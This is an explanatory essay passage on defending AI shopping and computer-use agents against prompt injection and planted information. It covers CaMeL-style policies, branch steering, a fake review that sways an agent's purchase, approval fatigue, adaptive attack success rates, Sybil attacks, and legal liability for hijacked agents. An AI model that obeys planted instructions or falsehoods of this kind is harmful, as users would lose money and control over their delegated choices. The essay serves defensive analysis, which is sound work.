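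A value made from two others carries the origins of both, and only someone allowed to read both may read it. A policy might allow the agent to send a document $d$ to an address $r$ only if $r$ is in $\mathrm{readers}(d)$. The stranger's address isn't in that set, so the interpreter blocks the email even though both models were fooled or uninformed.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. (The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Someone has to write the policies, and the guarantee is only as good as they are. A determined attacker may still learn something from indirect signs, such as how many times a program repeats a step.

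CaMeL works least well when the next step depends on what a document says. If the user asks the agent to do whatever tasks are in an email, the privileged model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Agents that work through a screen are a harder case, since they normally look at the display before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) had a trusted planner write out all the branches of a task in advance. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. It still allowed what the paper calls branch steering, in which an attacker alters the screen so that the agent takes a branch that the plan permits but the user wouldn't have wanted.

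Branch steering points to a limit of the whole approach. Suppose a user asks for the best-reviewed coffee grinder under 80 dollars. The privileged model writes a sensible program: search, collect the reviews $r_j$ of each grinder $j$, have the quarantined model give them a score $s(r_j)$, and buy

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \; s(r_j).$$

In a review, a seller falsely claims that an independent laboratory rated its grinder the most durable. The grinder's score rises, the program buys it, and the purchase passes every check. The price is within the limit, the payment goes to the shop, and the labels correctly show that the choice was based on reviews, as the user wanted. A policy that stopped strangers' text from influencing the choice would block the attack, but it would also prevent the program from doing the task.

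CaMeL still helps here, because the false review can't make the agent reveal the user's address or buy a television. Even a successful lie can affect only the decisions that the user had already let outside opinions influence.

### Asking a person

An agent can also ask the user for confirmation before it pays, deletes or sends something. Google includes this step among Gemini's defences, and CaMeL uses it when a policy doesn't permit an action.

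Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works only if the person reads the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding program approved 93% of permission requests, which was one reason it built auto mode. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but someone who has approved fifty requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. Franklin and colleagues expect attackers to exploit this inattention.

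Confirmation also works better against some attacks than others. A careful user has a good chance of spotting a hijacked agent if the screen reads "Pay $300 to an unknown account". A screen that reads "Pay $78 for this grinder" has the same weakness as a signed cart, because it leaves out the offers that the agent ranked lower. Showing the runner-up and the main reason for the choice might help, though the agent would then save the user less time. It seems sensible to ask for confirmation only when an action is costly or hard to reverse.

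### Is the problem going away?

In December 2025, OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection. The following April, Gavish (2026), a Google engineer, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen substantially. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks chosen by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 33.6% within ten attempts. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives rates of 0.1% on the first attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Cheaper models, which businesses are likely to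 use for routine purchases, seem to be improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5.

These figures come from different collections of attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The same model can also get a worse score when the test changes. In July, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time. In September the figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan changed the benchmark and Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the part it reports.

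A better attacker makes a much bigger difference. In the coding tests, Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards. A version trained for longer and on more varied attacks succeeded in 90.93%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had already found this pattern across 12 published defences. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google also found that simple defences worked against basic attacks but did worse against adaptive ones. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks should therefore count for little until someone has tried hard to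 beat that particular defence.

The 91% isn't a forecast either, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about attacks on one company's internal agent, but it is less reassuring for a popular shopping assistant that anyone can buy.

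Comparing companies is harder because they publish different things. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that Anthropic had reported injection results for four kinds of environment and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3.x. The clearest figure for OpenAI's autumn models is the 97.13% resistance that Cross reported for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in discussing its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same is true of injection tests.

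Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model. This was the best result outside the Claude family, and most other rivals' rates were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the numbers were published by a competitor, and Anthropic wasn't certain which safeguards the other companies had switched on.

Attacks on the best current agents take far more effort than they did a year ago, but no developer has shown that a well-resourced attacker will fail. David C concluded from this that designers should plan for some attacks to succeed, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

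### Protecting a group of agents

The defences so far protect one agent at a time, mostly from planted instructions. They would do little against a false report that every agent in a market reads and reasonably believes. Defences against such a report have to address the information itself or the rules for how agents deal with each other.

**Verified identity.** In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that one actor can practically always create Sybil identities unless a trusted authority verifies each participant's identity. If 20 honest traders have reviewed a supplier, an attacker needs 21 fake ones to outvote them, which costs almost nothing when accounts are free but 1,050 dollars if each verified account costs 50. Verification therefore makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, and it doesn't stop a real trader from lying under its own name. It also takes away anonymity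 from honest participants who may have good reasons to want it. Websites and banks have long checked people's identities, but as a defence for groups of language-model agents, identity checks are still mostly a proposal.

**Independent sources.** If three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, then at least two are wrong at the same time in

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

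of cases. If all three copied the same report, the figure is still 10%. An agent that counts web pages can easily mistake the second situation for the first.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They had a model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combined the answers, so that one false passage couldn't affect how the model read the others. For some questions, they could prove that a limited number of planted passages wouldn't change the result. This is one of the few defences that work on plain falsehoods, but it fails if the attacker controls most of the passages, and it suits short factual questions better than tasks that require an agent to combine several documents. In a simpler example from the previous section, the fake DeBank site fooled no model that could also see the real one.

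**Varied models.** A market whose agents run on different models should be less likely to panic all at once. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that replaces half its agents with a rival developer's model may therefore get less protection than it expects. The study measured ordinary errors, and nobody seems to have tested whether a mixed market of shopping agents withstands planted information better than a uniform one.

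**Reputation.** A seller with a good record has something to lose by cheating. In a controlled experiment on eBay that Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, buyers paid about 8% more to an established seller than to new accounts run by the same person. But a reputation protects buyers only if a cheat can't start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that where new names are free, a community has to treat every newcomer with suspicion, including the honest ones. An agent that relies on reputations can also be misled by false ones. Attackers in the StakeBench tests used other people's agents to post distorted ratings, so the record itself needs protection.

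**Market rules.** A platform could hold back all offers until several have arrived, which would take away the advantage that agents give to the first one. Suppose grinder prices are spread evenly between 60 and 80 dollars. The expected lowest price among $n$ offers is

$$60 + \frac{20}{n+1} \text{ dollars},$$

or 70 dollars for one offer, 65 for three and 62 for nine. Most of the benefit comes from the first few offers, so a short wait might be enough. But if one actor runs three shops under different names, all three offers could be its own, and the rule would then need identity checks to support it.

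This remains a proposal for shopping agents, but financial markets offer some related evidence. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that stock exchanges should process orders in batches at short intervals, so that traders would compete on price rather than speed. Exchanges also use automatic pauses. During the Flash Crash of 2010, the exchange where the fund was selling its futures contracts stopped trading in them for five seconds. According to the official report, selling pressure eased during the pause and prices soon began to recover. This is only one episode, but it suggests that even a very short delay can interrupt a cascade. A pause wouldn't correct a false report, but it would give somebody time to check it.

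### Who answers for a hijacked agent?

Suppose a planted review makes a shopping agent buy a $300 grinder its user never wanted. The reviewer has vanished. The operator, the company that runs the agent, says it used a leading model and can't inspect the whole web. The model provider says it published its failure rates and the operator chose which powers to grant. The shop says a customer wrote the review. Each party controlled only part of what went wrong. Franklin and colleagues call this situation an "accountability gap".

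The clearest court decisions involve automated systems that went wrong without an attacker. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds after a death in his family. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but it's hard to fault the reasoning that a business can't avoid responsibility for what appears on its own website by blaming its software.

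Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes the same position. In March 2026, it told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to consumers, much as they are for their staff, even if another company supplied the agent. This covers a shop whose agent misleads a buyer, but offers less guidance on cases where a stranger misleads the buyer's agent.

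Contract law mostly treats people as bound by the choices of the software they use. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person was aware of it. The Act lets an individual undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's automated system, such as pressing the wrong button, but that rule doesn't obviously cover mistakes made by the individual's own agent.

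A case from Singapore shows how hard it can be to escape such a contract. In 2017, a fault on the currency exchange Quoine led its automated system to trade with the firm B2C2's program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. The majority judged whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and he hadn't known that such a mistake would occur. On that approach, a seller who plants false text for agents would be in a much weaker position than B2C2, because the purpose was to deceive them. A seller whose agent drifted into exaggeration, as happened in the *Toolflation* markets, could say that it didn't know about the exaggeration.

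The shopper might ask the card company for a refund instead. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to 50 dollars, but a hijacked agent's purchase may not count as unauthorised, because the shopper gave the agent the card and told it to buy something.

Product liability law lets victims claim compensation from the developer, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Union's new directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in deciding whether it is defective. A developer also can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because an outsider contributed to the damage. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a coffee grinder.

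Site owners often have the strongest legal protection. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields a website from liability for what its users post. EU law protects a host until it knows about illegal content and fails to act. Neither law protects a site owner that writes the injection itself, as Alibaba Cloud did. Shielding site owners from liability for planted reviews is a little perverse, because a shop can remove such a review for every agent at once, while each operator has to defend against it separately. A duty to act on reports of injections, which the EU rule already implies where the content is illegal, would shift some of the work to site owners, who can do it with the least effort.

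### Manipulated markets and unintended cartels

Financial law already covers some attacks on groups of agents. US law has expressly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010. In 2015, in the first criminal trial under that ban, a jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose program had misled other firms' trading programs. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also forbids spreading false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, including over the internet, if the person knew or should have known they were false. Neither rule requires a human to have read the signal, so a fabricated financial report aimed at trading agents would fit well within them.

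A false report that cafés back out of joint orders would not fall under market manipulation law, because no financial instrument is involved. Other laws apply less clearly. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule against fake reviews covers businesses that invent customers, and US law lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising. But a hidden order to choose one product over another may contain no false statement. A court would have to decide whether an instruction that no customer could see is deceptive or unfair in itself. It probably should be treated that way, since its only purpose is to override the choice the customer delegated to the agent.

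Competition law may not cover manipulation that leads sellers' agents to raise prices together. Price-fixing law generally requires an agreement or other coordination between competitors. If an outsider falsifies a demand index and each seller's agent responds independently by raising prices, customers pay more even though the sellers may not have coordinated.

A European case suggests when companies might be held responsible for the actions of a system they use. Eturas ran an online booking system shared by many Lithuanian travel agencies. Its administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts, and the system then applied the cap. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. But an agency that did know could be presumed to have taken part unless it objected publicly, reported the cap, or offered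 other evidence that it hadn't taken part.

The agencies in that case had people who might or might not have opened the message. With agents, a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has read. A seller that never looks at its agent's records could plausibly plead ignorance, but a seller would have a much weaker excuse if it found its agent setting prices based on a planted signal and left it running because profits were up.
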